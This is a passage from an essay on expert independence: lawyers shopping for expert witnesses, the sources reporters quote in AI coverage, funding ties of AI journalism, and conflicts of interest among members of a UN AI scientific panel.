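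Rule 702 doesn't prevent lawyers from shopping for experts. Suppose a claim is false, but each expert has a 20% chance of honestly believing it. If the experts' opinions are independent, a lawyer who consults ten of them has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one who will support the claim. The lawyer usually doesn't have to tell the court about the others. The hired expert may be sincere and use a respectable method, but the jury can't infer from the testimony that most specialists agree with it. Judges can appoint their own experts but rarely do.

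### Whom reporters quote

Journalists have no equivalent of Rule 702, and often have only a few hours to find an available expert. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen at Oxford counted the sources in eight months of AI coverage by six British news outlets in 2018. About a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The sample predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whom reporters quote in 2026, when AI companies are much richer and their critics much better organised.

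Such counts also depend on whether they tally people or quotations. If a story quotes an OpenAI executive six times and two professors once each, industry provides a third of the people but three-quarters of the quotations. Neither count measures whether the reporter believed the sources, since a story may quote a company at length to show that it was wrong.

Funding can influence coverage before a reporter contacts any sources. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, relays a Semafor report that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a reporter paid through a Tarbell Center for AI Journalism fellowship. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI and was mentioned in the reporter's story. NBC's readers had good reason to want to know about that connection. But OpenAI has its own interest in discrediting critical coverage,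 and in Roush's account it didn't identify anything false in the story.

Financial ties don't always produce favourable coverage. Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network, and Omidyar's fund supports the UN panel, yet the site published Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel. The site disclosed its grants below the article, and also disclosed that Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

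### Inside knowledge and independence on the UN panel

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as what unreleased models can do and which safeguards engineers bypass when they are in a hurry, but they also depend on those companies for their pay. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on the private sector in ways that avoid conflicts of interest, but this is hard to do.

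Five of the 40 people on the UN panel's membership list work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce or Sberbank, and the EU's rule would probably exclude all five. At least three others run or help to run smaller companies. Román Orús, for example, co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. Whether the EU's rule would exclude them too depends on whether their companies count as AI providers.

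The limit on nationalities does not limit how many members work in one country. Only two members are listed as American, but eight have posts at American universities, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Senegalese at Princeton. A member's nationality may be a poor guide to whose grants she depends on. Five members work for companies, but more may have a commercial interest, because companies fund much AI research and academics can have industry ties too.

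Members with these conflicts bring the panel less inside knowledge than we might expect. No member is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies behind many of the models and incidents that governments are now arguing about. A research director at Meta can explain how large laboratories work in general but is unlikely to know what OpenAI found in a test last week.

The five members' potential influence depends on how the panel defines consensus, which it has not published. If a statement needed 32 of the 40 members' support, the five would need four allies to block it, but if it needed all 40, any one of them could block it alone. This is a practical reason to publish the rule, whatever one thinks of the members.

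The panel could also have company staff answer its questions without helping to write its conclusions, since its founding resolution lets it consult outside experts informally. It would then have to publish what they told it so that readers could judge their influence. Company staff might be less candid if their answers were published, but they already have trade secrets to protect when they sit on the panel.

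Until the rules change, readers can compare each finding with the interests of the people who approved it. The report praises AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. One panel member leads research at Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, so the claim favours her employer, but biologists with no connection to the company can check it. The report also warns that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". This is awkward for companies that sell such systems, so it is somewhat more persuasive coming from a panel that includes their employees. It would be more persuasive still if we knew those employees agreed with it, but the panel's disclaimer allows any member to disagree.
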